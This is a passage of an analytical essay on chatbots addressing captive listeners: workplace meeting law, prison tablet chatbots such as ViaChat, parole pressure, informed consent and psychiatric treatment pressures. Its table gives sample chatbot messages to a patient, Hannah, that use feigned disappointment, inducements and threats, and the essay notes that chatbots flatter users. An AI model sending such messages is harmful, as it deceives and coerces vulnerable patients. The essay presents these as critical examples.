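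The Amazon decision may not last either. In May 2026 the NLRB's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, asked the board to reverse it. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would begin rethinking the union-friendly rulings of the Biden years. The first ruling it reversed, in September, was about workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. In early December 2026 the federal ban on compulsory meetings still appeared to be in force, though probably not for long. Some states had their own bans, which court decisions had left in place for the time being when Ryan (2026) surveyed them in March.

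### The employers' case

The employers have a good legal argument against SB 399. A fruit grower who believes that a proposed regulation will close his packing shed might call his workers together for half an hour, on full pay, to tell them so. He could have made them spend the same half hour on forklift safety or the sales figures without SB 399 applying, because the law covered only his opinions about politics or religion. It therefore protected workers from a particular kind of message rather than protecting their time or quiet, and political opinion is the kind of message that the First Amendment protects most strongly.

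California replied that it was regulating conduct, the punishment of absent workers, and not speech. Bruenig (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* that the appeal court rejected this argument because nobody could tell whether the grower had broken the law without examining what he said at the meeting. The law also risks silencing employers, because almost any business talks to its staff about regulation, and an employer who isn't sure where information ends and opinion begins may say nothing.

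The employers' best point is that governments with very different politics could use the same power. Florida passed a law restricting compulsory workplace sessions that promoted certain ideas about race and sex, and a federal appeal court held in 2024 that the law regulated speech. The California judges relied on that decision. If one state may protect workers from their employer's politics, another may protect them from diversity training, and each will choose the subjects its majority dislikes. The same objection applies to the labour board's rule, which singles out meetings about unions. Marvin Kaplan, the board member who dissented in the Amazon case, wrote that the conflict between the ban and the Constitution was "manifest" (Fortune, 2024).

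Still, a right to speak does not obviously include a right to fire people for leaving the room. Bhagwat remarks that the constitutional right to own a gun does not cover armed robbery. His worry about one-to-many speech does not help employers much either, because those who stay in a meeting can still listen after a worker walks out. Tallman observes that neither the Supreme Court nor his own court has used the doctrine to uphold a law like SB 399, but that does not show that they never should.

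The employers are right, though, that legislators should not choose the subjects. A law that banned hospital assistants from promoting rehabilitation programmes would have the same defect as SB 399. A law requiring an assistant to drop any subject the patient has declined would leave the choice to her, but even this law might fail in court. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *Hill* that any restriction on unwanted speech is based on content, because it depends on how the listener reacts to what is said, and *McCullen* gives that view some support. The companies that run assistants may also claim a right to choose what their assistants present, since a majority of the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment strongly protects social media platforms' choices about what to show.

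Public institutions are in a simpler position because the government may decide what messages its own systems deliver. A county hospital, for example, doesn't need a statute to restrain its own assistant. The hospital's wish to fill places on the programme is more likely to be an obstacle than the Constitution is.

### A refusal with no penalty and no record

The labour board's conditions for voluntary meetings may outlast the ruling that contains them, because they describe what workers need in order to refuse freely. Employers may not penalise workers for refusing to attend, and they may not keep attendance records. The ban on penalties would protect workers very little without the ban on records, because a supervisor who knows who stayed away can give those people worse shifts three months later, and none of them will be able to prove why. Workers understand this, so many of them will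 attend a "voluntary" meeting if somebody at the door is ticking off names.

Workers who do attend the meeting are not safe either. According to Fortune's account of the board's ruling, an employer will notice workers who speak up or ask questions, and those workers may fear reprisals. A chatbot can observe refusals and questions far more closely than a manager can. It can record that Dorothy closed the rehabilitation video after ten seconds, asked whether the programme was really necessary, and took longer to answer when the chatbot mentioned her daughter. Most software keeps a log by default, whereas a manager has to decide to take attendance. Dorothy already suspects that the ward regards patients who decline as difficult. If the people who set her discharge date can read the log, she has no reason to believe a promise that refusing is harmless.

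An assistant can respect a refusal only if it remembers it, a complication that did not arise with the meeting rules. The US government's Do Not Call Registry, which Bhagwat cites as a lawful way of protecting unwilling listeners, is a list of people who have refused. Dorothy's "no" must likewise be stored, so it matters who can see it and what they can do with it. The assistant could keep an instruction not to raise the programme, with no reason attached, where the ward staff cannot read it and the system cannot use it to find a better approach for the next attempt.

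The hospital will also have a proper reason to record some refusals. If Dorothy turns down the programme, her doctors need to note that she is going home, because they have to plan her care without it. But declining a treatment is different from declining to listen to an argument for it, and her doctors don't need to know that she muted the breakfast messages.

The assistant might avoid most refusals by mentioning the programme and its alternatives once to every patient who could benefit, and then discussing it only with those who ask. The hospital would have met its duty to inform Dorothy, and she would not have to say no every morning. Staff should not see who asks for more information. The labour board prohibited all attendance records, not just lists of absentees, because anyone who knows who attended can work out who did not. Staff on a ward of twelve patients could identify the three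 who were not interested in the same way, from a list of the nine who were.

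## Chatbots on prison tablets

Dorothy will leave the hospital and its assistant in about a month. A prisoner may spend years with one approved device, issued by the institution that also controls his visits, his cell and much of what a parole board reads about him. In 2019, 12 American states had tablets in their prisons. *Prison Banned Books Week* (Wessler and Luna, 2024) reports that five years later at least 48 prison systems had them or were introducing them. Chatbots have now begun to reach prisoners, who have very few other places to check an answer.

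### One contract for nearly everything

A corrections department, or a county for a local jail, invites companies to bid and signs a contract with one. The company supplies the tablets and the network, and sells whatever content the department permits. In Washington State, a single contract with the company Securus covers phone calls, messages, games, films, music and podcasts, according to a report by the Washington State Department of Corrections (2026). In New York City's jails, the Securus platform also provides the law library and takes orders for the commissary, the shop where prisoners buy food and soap. In a notice, the New York City Department of Correction also mentions the platform's "critical intelligence functions", so people there look up their legal rights on the same platform that staff use to gather information about them.

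Securus, owned by Aventiv, and ViaPath, formerly Global Tel Link, dominate this business. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that tracks prison contractors, counts more than 3,400 prisons and jails that use Securus and nearly 2,000 that use ViaPath. The third-largest supplier has about 230. Wessler and Luna estimate that the two leaders control roughly 80 per cent of both the phone and messaging markets in prisons and jails, and their 2024 list shows each supplying tablets to 19 prison systems. A prisoner can't switch suppliers unless he is transferred.

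In the largest recent contract, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced on 8 July 2026 that everyone in its custody would get a tablet. ABC News' *Federal inmates could soon have their own tablets in prison* (2026) puts that at more than 153,000 people. Securus will supply the tablets under a four-year contract with three optional extra years, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Awards Tablet Contract*. The tablets will carry school courses, rehabilitation programmes, health information and religious material. They will also replace paper commissary orders and request forms, so prisoners who do not want to use a tablet may still need one to buy basic items such as soap.

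The bureau told Correctional News that it did not have to commit any of its own money, because sales of phone calls, music and other services to prisoners will fund the contract. Bidders had to quote prices per message, per minute of conversation and per minute of film, according to HigherGov's *Federal Bureau of Prisons Inmate Tablet Implementation Initiative*. In March officials added a sentence forbidding suppliers to restrict data for applications that earn no revenue, apparently because they had noticed that a company that sells films by the minute has little reason to make free courses load quickly.

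The same commercial pressure affects what prisoners can read. Prisons ban some books, and tablet companies choose which others to license. Wessler and Luna found that Securus tablets in Georgia offered none of the best-selling books published since 2000. Security concerns are unlikely to explain the absence of books like Harry Potter. Most of the e-books on prison tablets come from Project Gutenberg, a free collection of books old enough that their copyright has expired. These are of little use to a prisoner who wants to check a chatbot's advice about becoming an electrician.

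Staff can read prisoners' messages, and software now helps them. On 26 February 2026, ViaPath launched a product that scans message histories between prisoners and their outside contacts, then gives staff summaries and risk indicators (ViaPath, 2026). It looks for gang activity, escape plans and "behavioral shifts", which could include a lot of ordinary unhappiness. The company delivered more than 700 million such messages in 2025. The federal bureau has a five-year, $106 million contract with another firm, Leo Technologies, for AI translation and transcription of prisoners' communications.

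### What disappears with the supplier

When a prison changes its tablet supplier, prisoners can lose everything on their old tablets. Michelle Shoemaker, who is in prison in Tennessee, had spent more than $1,000 on songs and games over nine years. Her tablet also held the last words her mother wrote to her. The state confiscated it in March 2025 after signing with ViaPath. *Incarcerated People Lose Treasured Media When Prisons Change Tablet Contracts* (Quandt, 2026) reports that nothing from it reached her new device. Shoemaker and another woman sued a year later, arguing that the state had taken their property without compensation. They want to represent everyone in Tennessee's prisons who lost purchases in the change, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Shoemaker v. Strada*.

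California is moving in the opposite direction, from ViaPath to Securus, under a four-year contract worth $189 million. The state corrections department's *Tablets and Telephones* states that photos, messages and purchased media will not transfer. Prisoners can print photos and messages before the changeover, at five cents for a black-and-white page. The price of a message was meant to fall from five cents to three, while games and internet radio, which had been free, now cost money. Prison Legal News' *Digital Tablet Shift Brings Added Cost, Lost Data to Prisoners in California* reports that Securus charged some people more than the agreed three cents at the first prison to switch. After advocates complained and journalists asked about it, the company restored the price and gave every prisoner there a $10 credit.

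These losses are technically avoidable. New Jersey reached an agreement with both companies to transfer music, emails and photos, a corrections spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Scott (2026) reports in *Why Missouri's Switch in Prison Tablet Companies Worries Users* that Missouri, which is negotiating its own move to ViaPath, expects most media except games to carry over but has promised nothing. Jessica Groza, one of the prisoners Scott interviewed, has about 360 songs and 60 games, but she worries most about photographs of her father, niece and grandparents, who have died.

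All of this affects how a prisoner sees a recommendation on the same screen. Dorothy's hospital controls her breakfast and messages for a few weeks, whereas Groza's prison controls whether she can see her father's face. Prisons can also switch off parts of a tablet without changing supplier. The Lee Adjustment Center in Kentucky disabled the phone apps on its tablets, according to Prison Phone Justice. A prisoner like Groza has good reason to avoid displeasing whoever runs the device, even if nobody has threatened her.

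### ViaChat in a Kentucky jail

ViaPath launched ViaChat, its first AI chatbot for prisoners, on 17 February 2026. The chatbot had been running since September 2025 at the Laurel County Correctional Center in Kentucky, a jail with 640 residents. BriefGlance's *AI for a Second Chance* (2026), a business-news summary of ViaPath's press release, describes ViaChat as a career guide that asks about a person's hobbies, schooling and past jobs, suggests careers and gives encouraging feedback. Users have also asked it about preparing for release, professional communication and the Second Chance Act, a federal law on re-entry. That law gives grants to governments and non-profit organisations rather than to released prisoners. Users could easily misunderstand this, so the chatbot would need to get it right.

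The company reports about 1,000 sessions a day, and a second BriefGlance summary says they last eight minutes on average. That makes about 133 hours of conversation a day, or twelve and a half minutes per resident. This is a lot for a career guide, but the figures don't show whether most of the jail used it a little or a small group used it constantly, or whether anyone found a job. People in jail are often bored, and a free conversation would be popular even if its advice were mediocre. BriefGlance cites an "expert consensus" that the product is promising but doesn't name an expert. Nobody outside the company appears to have published an evaluation of it.

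ViaChat starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, which ViaPath presents as a way of making users feel safe. This limits persuasion, because the chatbot can't use several weeks of conversations to work out that a man gives way whenever it mentions his children. But it also can't take his earlier refusals into account. ViaPath still keeps a record of the sessions, which are "securely logged for quality assurance and ongoing improvement", according to BriefGlance's account of the release. Unless users can reopen their old sessions, ViaPath can later check exactly what the chatbot told a man about his prospects, while he has to rely on his memory.

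Who else can see those logs matters, but ViaPath's public description leaves this unclear. The company announced its message-scanning product nine days after ViaChat and described it as covering messages to outside contacts, not chatbot sessions. The two products may be unrelated. A careful prisoner would still assume that staff could read both, and would, for example, leave jobs that paid him in cash out of his work history.

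### Better than nothing, and perhaps better than that

The case for putting chatbots in prisons is strong. ViaChat is free for users and jails. It is available at hours when no careers adviser would be, and many jails have no careers adviser anyway. Antonio Sadler, who helped design it, served a sentence himself and says he built it around the difficulties he had, especially in finding work. The jailer at Laurel County says it gives residents a constructive outlet without adding to his staff's work. Prison Legal News points out that tablets in general let people contact their families during lockdowns, when they can't reach the wall phones.

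The best account of what a chatbot can do for a prisoner is The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison. Here’s Why I Built an AI Chatbot* (2026). In it, CJ explains how he set up a chatbot called Nova for his father, Charles Jones Sr., who has been in prison in Missouri since CJ was a year old. Jones used to ring CJ and ask him to look things up, such as the progress of a bill. CJ began pasting the questions into ChatGPT and reading out the answers. He eventually decided that he was no longer adding anything, so he made Nova a contact on his father's Securus tablet. If Nova finds a picture of an old Corvette, it describes the car in words, as CJ used to do over the phone. Now that CJ doesn't have to look things up for his father, they spend their calls talking about their lives.

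Nova comes from outside the prison, from a relative with no interest in filling places on a prison course. But it depends on the prison's messaging system, and if Missouri moves to ViaPath, CJ will have to find out whether Nova can move too. He warns users that Nova makes mistakes and that they should not use it for legal or medical advice.

Julian Adler of the Center for Justice Innovation, an American organisation that works on court and prison reform, gives a broader reason not to dismiss such tools. He notes in *Sympathy for the Robots*, a brief published in June 2026, that the Los Angeles County jails hold just under 6,000 people with documented mental health needs on any given day. When community care fails, he argues, a jail or a chatbot fills the gap. He supports human oversight but warns that requiring it everywhere could make the technology too expensive in the places where human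 help is hardest to find. He also argues that critics compare chatbots with an idealised clinician, while human therapists also flatter their clients and mistake the effects of losing a home or a child for symptoms of an illness.

Comparing a chatbot with nothing is fair where it replaces nothing, but companies do not always sell these products that way. Securus Technologies told sheriffs in May 2026 that two of its tablet tools needed "no new classes, no overtime, and no additional officers". The law professor Nila Bala, who doesn't want to get rid of tablets, told Law360 in *Electronic Tablets Allow Inmates To Connect* that prisons can use them as an excuse to cancel classes taught in person. Any prison could settle whether its chatbot has replaced anything by publishing its hours of human teaching and counselling before and after the chatbot arrived. If the hours fall, the chatbot has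 to be compared with the teaching or counselling it replaced.

### What researchers may offer a prisoner

The strictest American rules on influencing prisoners govern research. Drug and cosmetics companies used to test products on inmates, who could often earn far more as test subjects than at any prison job. In 1978 the federal health department added protections for prisoners to its research regulations, now Subpart C of 45 CFR 46. These protections are based on the idea that imprisonment may itself prevent someone from making a "truly voluntary and uncoerced decision" about taking part.

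A review board must approve each study, and its members must include a prisoner or someone able to represent prisoners. The board compares the advantages of taking part with ordinary life in that prison, including the food, medical care and pay. If the advantages are large enough to impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks, the study may not go ahead. The board also needs adequate assurance that parole boards will ignore whether someone took part, and researchers must tell every prisoner this in advance.

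Small rewards matter much more in prison. The Securus Technologies education platform rewards progress with call minutes and commissary items. These would hardly tempt anyone outside, but The Philadelphia Inquirer cites an objector to New Jersey's new tablets who notes that many prisoners there earn less than $2 a day. For someone on that wage, a few dollars' worth of calls to his daughter is several days' pay. Offering such a reward for learning fractions seems harmless. It would be more troubling if a prison gave call minutes for confiding in a chatbot, because a poor prisoner would in effect be selling his privacy.

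The rules probably did not apply to the ViaChat pilot. They cover research that the health department conducts or funds, and define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A company that logs sessions to improve its own product can normally classify this as product development. So a university with a federal health grant would need a board's approval to interview the 640 residents of Laurel County about the chatbot, but the company could give them the chatbot without that approval.

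Copying the rule on parole directly into prison education would be a mistake, though, because a course on controlling violence, unlike a drug trial, may have a great deal to do with whether a man is safe to release. Legislators sometimes attach rewards to such courses. Federal prisoners convicted of recent crimes have no parole, but under the First Step Act of 2018 many of them can earn 10 or 15 days of credit towards earlier release or transfer for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes. A norm that forbade any link between courses and release would abolish that scheme, and most prisoners would not welcome the change.

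### What courts let prisons do

When prisoners challenge a rule in court, the prison has to meet a much lower standard than researchers do. In *Turner v. Safley* (1987), a Missouri case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on most letters between inmates of different prisons but struck down a rule that stopped nearly all prisoners from marrying. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a prison rule which restricts constitutional rights is valid if it is "reasonably related to legitimate penological interests". Judges ask whether the rule has a rational connection to its purpose and whether prisoners have other ways to exercise the right. They also consider how accommodating the right would affect guards and other inmates, and whether the prison had an easy alternative.

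If a prison blocked Nova, the prison's lawyers could cite security and argue that prisoners can still get information through phone calls, letters and visits. The argument about alternatives should weaken as a prison moves everything onto one device. But in *Beard v. Banks* (2006), the Court upheld a Pennsylvania policy that denied newspapers, magazines and personal photographs to prisoners in the state's most restrictive unit, even though they had no real substitute. The leading opinion accepted the state's explanation that going without these items would motivate prisoners to behave better. At least in extreme conditions, then, a prison may withhold news to change how a person acts, which goes well beyond making a recommendation.

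*Turner* concerns restrictions on prisoners and barely covers what a prison tells them. *McKune v. Lile* (2002) deals more directly with penalties for refusing a programme. Kansas wanted Robert Lile, who was in prison for rape, to join a treatment programme in which he would have to admit his crimes, including any he had never been charged with. If he refused, he would lose privileges such as visits and television and move to a higher-security unit. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this did not unconstitutionally compel him to incriminate himself. However, the leading opinion emphasised that refusing would not lengthen his sentence or affect his eligibility for parole.

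Courts are far less deferential about religion. James Kerr, a prisoner in Wisconsin, objected to compulsory meetings of Narcotics Anonymous, whose twelve steps refer repeatedly to God. If he stayed away, the prison could rate him a higher security risk and his chances of parole would suffer. In *Kerr v. Farrey* (1996) a federal appeal court held that the requirement violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. The court asked whether the state had acted, whether its action was coercive, and whether it was coercing people into something religious. In *Inouye v. Kemna* (2007) another appeal court found the principle so well established that a Buddhist could seek damages personally from the parole officer who had ordered him into a twelve-step programme.

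These rulings may still apply when a prison uses a private supplier. In a 2007 case about an evangelical programme in an Iowa prison, a federal appeal court treated the ministry that ran it as acting for the state. The state had argued that prisoners chose the programme freely, but they had no secular equivalent to choose. A tablet could create the same problem if the religious course is the only one it lists, or the only one its chatbot mentions, because the prisoner is offered no alternative.

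In these cases, the coercion lay in the consequences of refusing, and no one considered how politely the staff at Kerr's prison had asked him to take part. But the protection depends on whether the programme is religious. A prison that may not penalise a man for refusing Narcotics Anonymous may well be free to penalise him for refusing a secular anger management course, even if the pressure is identical.

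### Advice with a parole hearing in the background

Suppose that Luis, a prisoner serving six years for burglary, will see the parole board in five months. His prison adds a chatbot to its tablets and instructs it to raise enrolment on Thinking Ahead, a secular twelve-week course. Whenever Luis asks about work, the chatbot suggests the course. ViaChat, a career guidance chatbot, does nothing of this kind as far as its maker has described it, but it would take little change to make such a chatbot promote a course.

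Luis would first want to know whether refusing will hurt his chances of parole. If the board counts the course, the chatbot should tell him, since hiding it would leave him worse informed about the decision that matters most to him. Psychiatrists rank pressures on patients on a scale from persuasion to compulsion. A true warning about parole is hard to place on that scale, because the prison that passes it on may also write the report that makes it come true. It helps if the chatbot quotes the board's published criteria and names someone who can confirm them. If it only guesses that the course "looks good to the board", Luis may give up twelve weeks of paid work for no benefit.

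The parole board has a legitimate interest in whether Luis took the course, but much less in how he talked about it. He may have told the chatbot that the course sounded like a waste of time, or closed the tablet halfway through the chatbot's explanation. The labour board's principle that people need to be able to refuse to listen without a penalty or a record fits here. So does the research rule on parole, if it covers the conversation rather than the course. Before Luis types anything, the prison could promise him that neither the parole board nor the staff who write reports for it will see the chats. Exceptions for threats of violence would be reasonable if the prison tells him about them too.

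Federal agencies must now require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy, according to the Department of Energy's guidance to its own buyers (2026). The Bureau of Prisons added a clause on language models to its tablet contract in March, probably for the same purpose. Truth-seeking and neutrality are sensible requirements, but a chatbot could meet both and still recommend Thinking Ahead to Luis every morning until his hearing.

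*The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?*, also by Adler and published by the Center for Justice Innovation in October 2026, proposes a test that comes closer to his situation. The test is whether the person using a chatbot "can question what it tells them, and knows who else is listening". The paper leaves aside whether a machine can understand someone as well as a person can. An official with a contract to sign next week can check both parts of the test without settling any argument about what chatbots are.

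It is unclear whether ViaChat passes the second part. Its maker disclosed the logging in a press release, which few prisoners will have read. To pass, ViaChat would have to show users on screen, before their first question and in words they understand, who can see the log and for how long.

The first part is harder to satisfy than it looks. Luis can type "are you sure?", but he would be asking the same system. Adler's June brief describes how chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, so if Luis objects, this one might abandon good advice as readily as bad. He needs another source, such as a teacher, a newspaper, a recent book or a son with a laptop, and the prison has some control over his access to all of them. He also can't question what the chatbot leaves out, such as a plumbing course at the same prison with a two-week waiting list.

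The test also doesn't cover repetition or penalties. Luis might know that the parole board reads every word and be free to question every claim, but still enrol because he is afraid not to. The research rules and the religion cases deal with that fear, so a prison would need their protections as well as Adler's.

Luis could ask for a printed copy of what the chatbot told him about the course. At California's prices, this would cost a few cents a page. He could then send the copy to his sister or his lawyer, who could call the parole board and ask whether the chatbot was right.

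## Hospital and psychiatric patients

Luis's prison could recommend a course to him without mentioning the alternatives. A hospital has less freedom when it recommends treatment, because doctors normally need the patient's *informed consent*. This rule is meant to address unequal knowledge, since a surgeon knows more than the patient about what an operation may do, but the patient has to live with the result.

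Consent is valid only if the doctor discloses the relevant facts and the patient understands them, has the capacity to decide, and decides voluntarily. An assistant like Dorothy's could help a lot with disclosure and understanding, because it can explain a scan at midnight, in Polish, for the fifth time. But it may not detect that she has stopped following the explanation after her afternoon painkillers, and it can keep asking for her consent indefinitely.

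### What doctors have to disclose

In 1959 William Spence, a surgeon in Washington, D.C., operated on the back of a teenager, Jerry Canterbury. Spence had told the boy's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other, although he put the risk of paralysis at about 1 per cent. Soon afterwards Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence's side argued that telling patients about such small risks was bad medicine. Judge Spotswood Robinson disagreed in the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). He held that patients decide for themselves what is in their interests, so doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, regardless of what other doctors usually disclose.

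British courts took much longer to accept this. The UK Supreme Court changed the law in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), which concerned a pregnant woman with diabetes. She had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, and had a policy of not telling such patients, because they would then ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments". A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

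*Montgomery* also bears on the free home physiotherapy visits that Dorothy's assistant left out, and here the managers' intentions hardly matter. If a court treated rehabilitation like other treatment, the visits would be a reasonable alternative and her doctor would have to make sure she knew about them. A doctor who relies on software to explain the options should therefore check what information it gave the patient.

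Another reason the justices gave for treating patients as capable adults was that people can now read about symptoms and treatments on the internet, in leaflets and through support groups. They wrote that it would be a mistake to see patients as "wholly dependent upon a flow of information from doctors". Dorothy is just as capable as the patients they had in mind, but she depends almost wholly on doctors for information because she can't look anything up. The hospital's duty to give her a complete picture ought therefore to be stricter.

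### When doctors may keep quiet

*Canterbury* allowed two exceptions, which Lee quotes in *Informed Consent* (2011). A doctor may treat without disclosure in an emergency if the patient cannot consent. A doctor may also withhold a risk if disclosing it would threaten the patient's health so seriously that disclosure becomes medically unwise, an exception lawyers call *therapeutic privilege*. Robinson warned that this second exception could undo the disclosure rule if courts did not keep it narrow. A doctor could not use it merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thought she needed.

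The UK Supreme Court set a similar limit. Doctors may withhold information about a risk if they reasonably consider that disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", but they may not withhold it to stop a patient from making a choice the doctors think is bad. The obstetrician's policy failed this test. *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception* (2018) reports that some Canadian courts have accepted therapeutic privilege, the exception that lets doctors withhold such information, while others have held that it is not part of the law. The article proposes that doctors should use the privilege only as a last resort, and only when disclosure would be significantly likely to cause substantial and prolonged harm.

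These limits would be hard to program. If the hospital told its assistant not to mention serious risks to anyone whose record includes an anxiety disorder, that would be a blanket policy, like the obstetrician's, but the exception requires a judgement about the individual patient. Under *Montgomery*, patients may decline information about risks. The assistant could therefore reasonably ask Dorothy how much she wants to know, as long as it leaves the decision to her.

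### When required information becomes pressure

Too much information can be a problem, as can too little, especially when a government chooses it. A Pennsylvania law from the 1980s required a doctor to tell a woman seeking an abortion about the procedure, its health risks and those of childbirth, and the probable age of the fetus. She also had to be told about optional state booklets on fetal development, adoption and child support, and then wait at least 24 hours. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld these rules. According to the leading opinion, a state may require truthful information that is not misleading, even if doing so expresses a preference for childbirth. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled *Casey* on whether there is a right to abortion, but the argument about information applies well beyond abortion.

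The Court's position has some merit. If a true and relevant fact changes a woman's mind, her decision is better informed, and it seems odd to object that someone told her. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented on this point, accepted giving her neutral facts about the procedure and its risks. He objected to the booklets because the state had designed them to persuade her while she was making a very personal decision.

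Later courts disagreed about laws that went further. A Texas law required the doctor to perform an ultrasound and describe the image. The woman could decline to look at the screen or hear the heartbeat, but in most cases she had to hear the description. A federal appeal court let Texas enforce the law in 2012. In 2014 another struck down a similar law in North Carolina, even though it let the woman look away and refuse to hear. The judges emphasised that she would be lying partly undressed on an examination table while her doctor delivered the state's message, and that the law had no exception for patients whom the message might harm.

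True statements can therefore put pressure on a listener who cannot refuse them, if the speaker has chosen them to push her one way. Corbin's standard for compelled listening, under which the information must incontrovertibly support the listener's autonomy, rules out some of these cases. A simpler check is whether people who choose the other option face the same requirements. Pennsylvania did not make women who wanted to give birth wait 24 hours or hear about a booklet on abortion. If Dorothy could join the rehabilitation programme with one tap but had to watch a four-minute video before declining it, the hospital would be pressing her to join even if everything in the video were true.

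### Nudging patients

A hospital can also influence patients without changing the information it gives them. Scott Halpern and colleagues showed this in a 2013 experiment with seriously ill patients who were filling in advance directives, the forms that record what care someone wants near the end of life. The forms came with comfort-focused care ticked, life-prolonging care ticked, or neither ticked, and patients were free to change the tick. When comfort-focused care was the default, 77 per cent of patients chose it, compared with 61 per cent when neither option was ticked and 43 per cent when life-prolonging care was the default.

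Defenders of nudging can use these figures to argue that many patients have no settled preference for a default to override. If most people choose comfort care when nobody steers them, a form with that option already ticked spares them some work at a terrible time, and anyone who disagrees can tick a different box. Opponents argue that if a pre-ticked box can shift the answer by 34 percentage points, the form partly records the hospital's preference, which doctors will later treat as the patient's own.

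Choosing what to emphasise in a conversation raises the same issue. *Persuasion or coercion?* (Valenti and Giacco, 2022) analysed focus groups with 227 mental health professionals in nine countries. One psychiatrist described a patient who knew he was depressed but didn't recognise his psychotic symptoms. The psychiatrist recommended a drug that treats both and stressed its effect on depression so that the patient would take it. Everything the patient heard was true, but he didn't learn the main reason his doctor wanted him to take the drug. That makes this kind of emphasis much harder to defend than a visible tick on a form.

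Instead of nudging patients, doctors can openly say what they recommend and why. The British guidance quoted in *Montgomery* allows this but forbids pressuring the patient to accept. An assistant could do the same by listing Dorothy's options in alphabetical order and then telling her which one her doctor prefers. This might influence her just as much, but she would know whom to ask about it.

### A ladder of treatment pressures

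In 2008, the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum arranged the ways of getting reluctant patients to accept treatment in a hierarchy, with clinicians needing a stronger justification at each higher level. Suppose Hannah, a patient with bipolar disorder, is on a psychiatric ward under a court order that lasts up to six weeks. She refuses an antipsychotic because she gained a lot of weight when she last took it. Her psychiatrist decides when she can leave but needs a separate order to medicate her by force. The ward has given her a tablet with a chatbot, which could send her any of these messages.

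| Rung | How it works | A chatbot's message to Hannah |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives reasons | "This drug lowers the risk of another episode, but it often causes weight gain. Would you like the figures for both?" |
| Interpersonal leverage | Uses the patient's attachment to someone | "We've talked every night this week. I'd be so disappointed if you gave up now." |
| Inducement | Offers something extra for accepting | "If you take it tonight, you can have an extra hour of films." |
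| Threat | Promises to make her worse off for refusing | "If you refuse again, you won't see your son on Sunday." |
| Compulsion | Overrides her refusal | "A judge has approved the injection. Two nurses will give it to you at three." |

A nurse who sent the second message might really be disappointed, but there is little reason to think that the chatbot would be. The chatbot's message therefore adds deception to the leverage, and Hannah might comply to spare feelings that don't exist.

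Offers and threats can be hard to tell apart. Szmukler and Appelbaum follow the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who compares the proposal with a *moral baseline*, how the speaker ought to treat the person anyway. If Hannah has no claim to extra films, the third message is an offer. If every patient is entitled to an hour in the garden, "take the tablet and you can go outside" is a threat, however kindly the chatbot phrases it. Valenti and Giacco's focus groups discussed a vaguer clinical example, in which a clinician offers a patient a lift to a sale of children's clothes, provided that she is "reasonably well". He never says whether this means taking her medication, but she assumes that it does.

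A chatbot may also make what Szmukler and Appelbaum call an *unwelcome prediction*, like the true warning about Luis's parole. It might tell Hannah, "You will probably be here longer if you don't take it." This may be true, since she may stay ill, but she cannot easily tell the prediction from a threat.

### Persuasion from people who hold the keys

The first message is among the mildest forms of influence on this ladder. In *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, Hempeler and colleagues (2024) argue that the same words can be coercive when staff have enough power over the listener. In their main example, Alex, who has schizophrenia, comes to a hospital to talk but doesn't want to stay. A security guard takes him to a room containing a bench with straps, like the one six people once forced him onto. The psychiatrist knows she has no legal grounds to keep him, and tells him only that she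 doesn't think he will get better alone and that he should stay for a while. Alex looks at the bench and at the guard outside the door, and agrees. In a second version, a friendly nurse waits with him in an ordinary consulting room, and the psychiatrist says exactly the same thing. Alex thinks about it and decides she may be right.

Hempeler and colleagues conclude that a proposal is coercive if the patient believes that refusing will leave him worse off than he has a right to be, the circumstances justify that belief, and he understandably sees no reasonable alternative. The psychiatrist need not intend to carry out the threat the patient perceives, or even know that he perceives one. A purely delusional fear would not count, because the circumstances would not justify it. An example is a patient who agrees because he thinks the psychiatrist will otherwise signal to mysterious people in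 his neighbourhood to attack him.

Some evidence suggests that such misunderstandings are common. Hempeler and colleagues cite a London study of 100 recently admitted psychiatric patients, in which two-thirds of those who had come voluntarily were unsure whether they were free to leave. In two other studies, nurses said they had used only persuasion in more than half of the cases where patients reported informal coercion. Staff may judge their own conduct too generously, or patients may be reading threats into ordinary advice. On this account, staff and patients could both be partly right, since a nurse can coerce someone without realising it.

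One objection is that this makes all advice on a psychiatric ward coercive, because staff always have some power there. Hempeler and colleagues reply that the power has to be prominent enough to justify the patient's fear, which it isn't in the second version of Alex's story. That seems right, but their definition works less well for patients who judge the staff's power correctly than for those who overestimate it. Suppose a judge really has approved Hannah's injection, for good reasons, and she swallows the tablet because she knows the nurses are coming. She is no worse off than she has a right to be, so by this definition nobody coerced her. Most people would say that the hospital did coerce her, perhaps justifiably.

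A screen layout can have the same effect as the bench with straps. If Hannah's tablet displays "Leave: under review" directly above the persuasive message, she could reasonably think the two are connected, even if the software does not link them. It also matters whom the chatbot seems to speak for. Hempeler and colleagues describe another patient, Mika, who needs a good report from her psychiatrist to get a place in supported housing. When he says he would be disappointed if she missed group therapy, she goes because she is afraid of a bad report. When a peer support worker who has no part in the report says the same thing, she can freely decide whether to go. A chatbot that reports to Hannah's psychiatrist is in the same position as Mika's psychiatrist, while one that cannot pass anything on is closer to the peer support worker.

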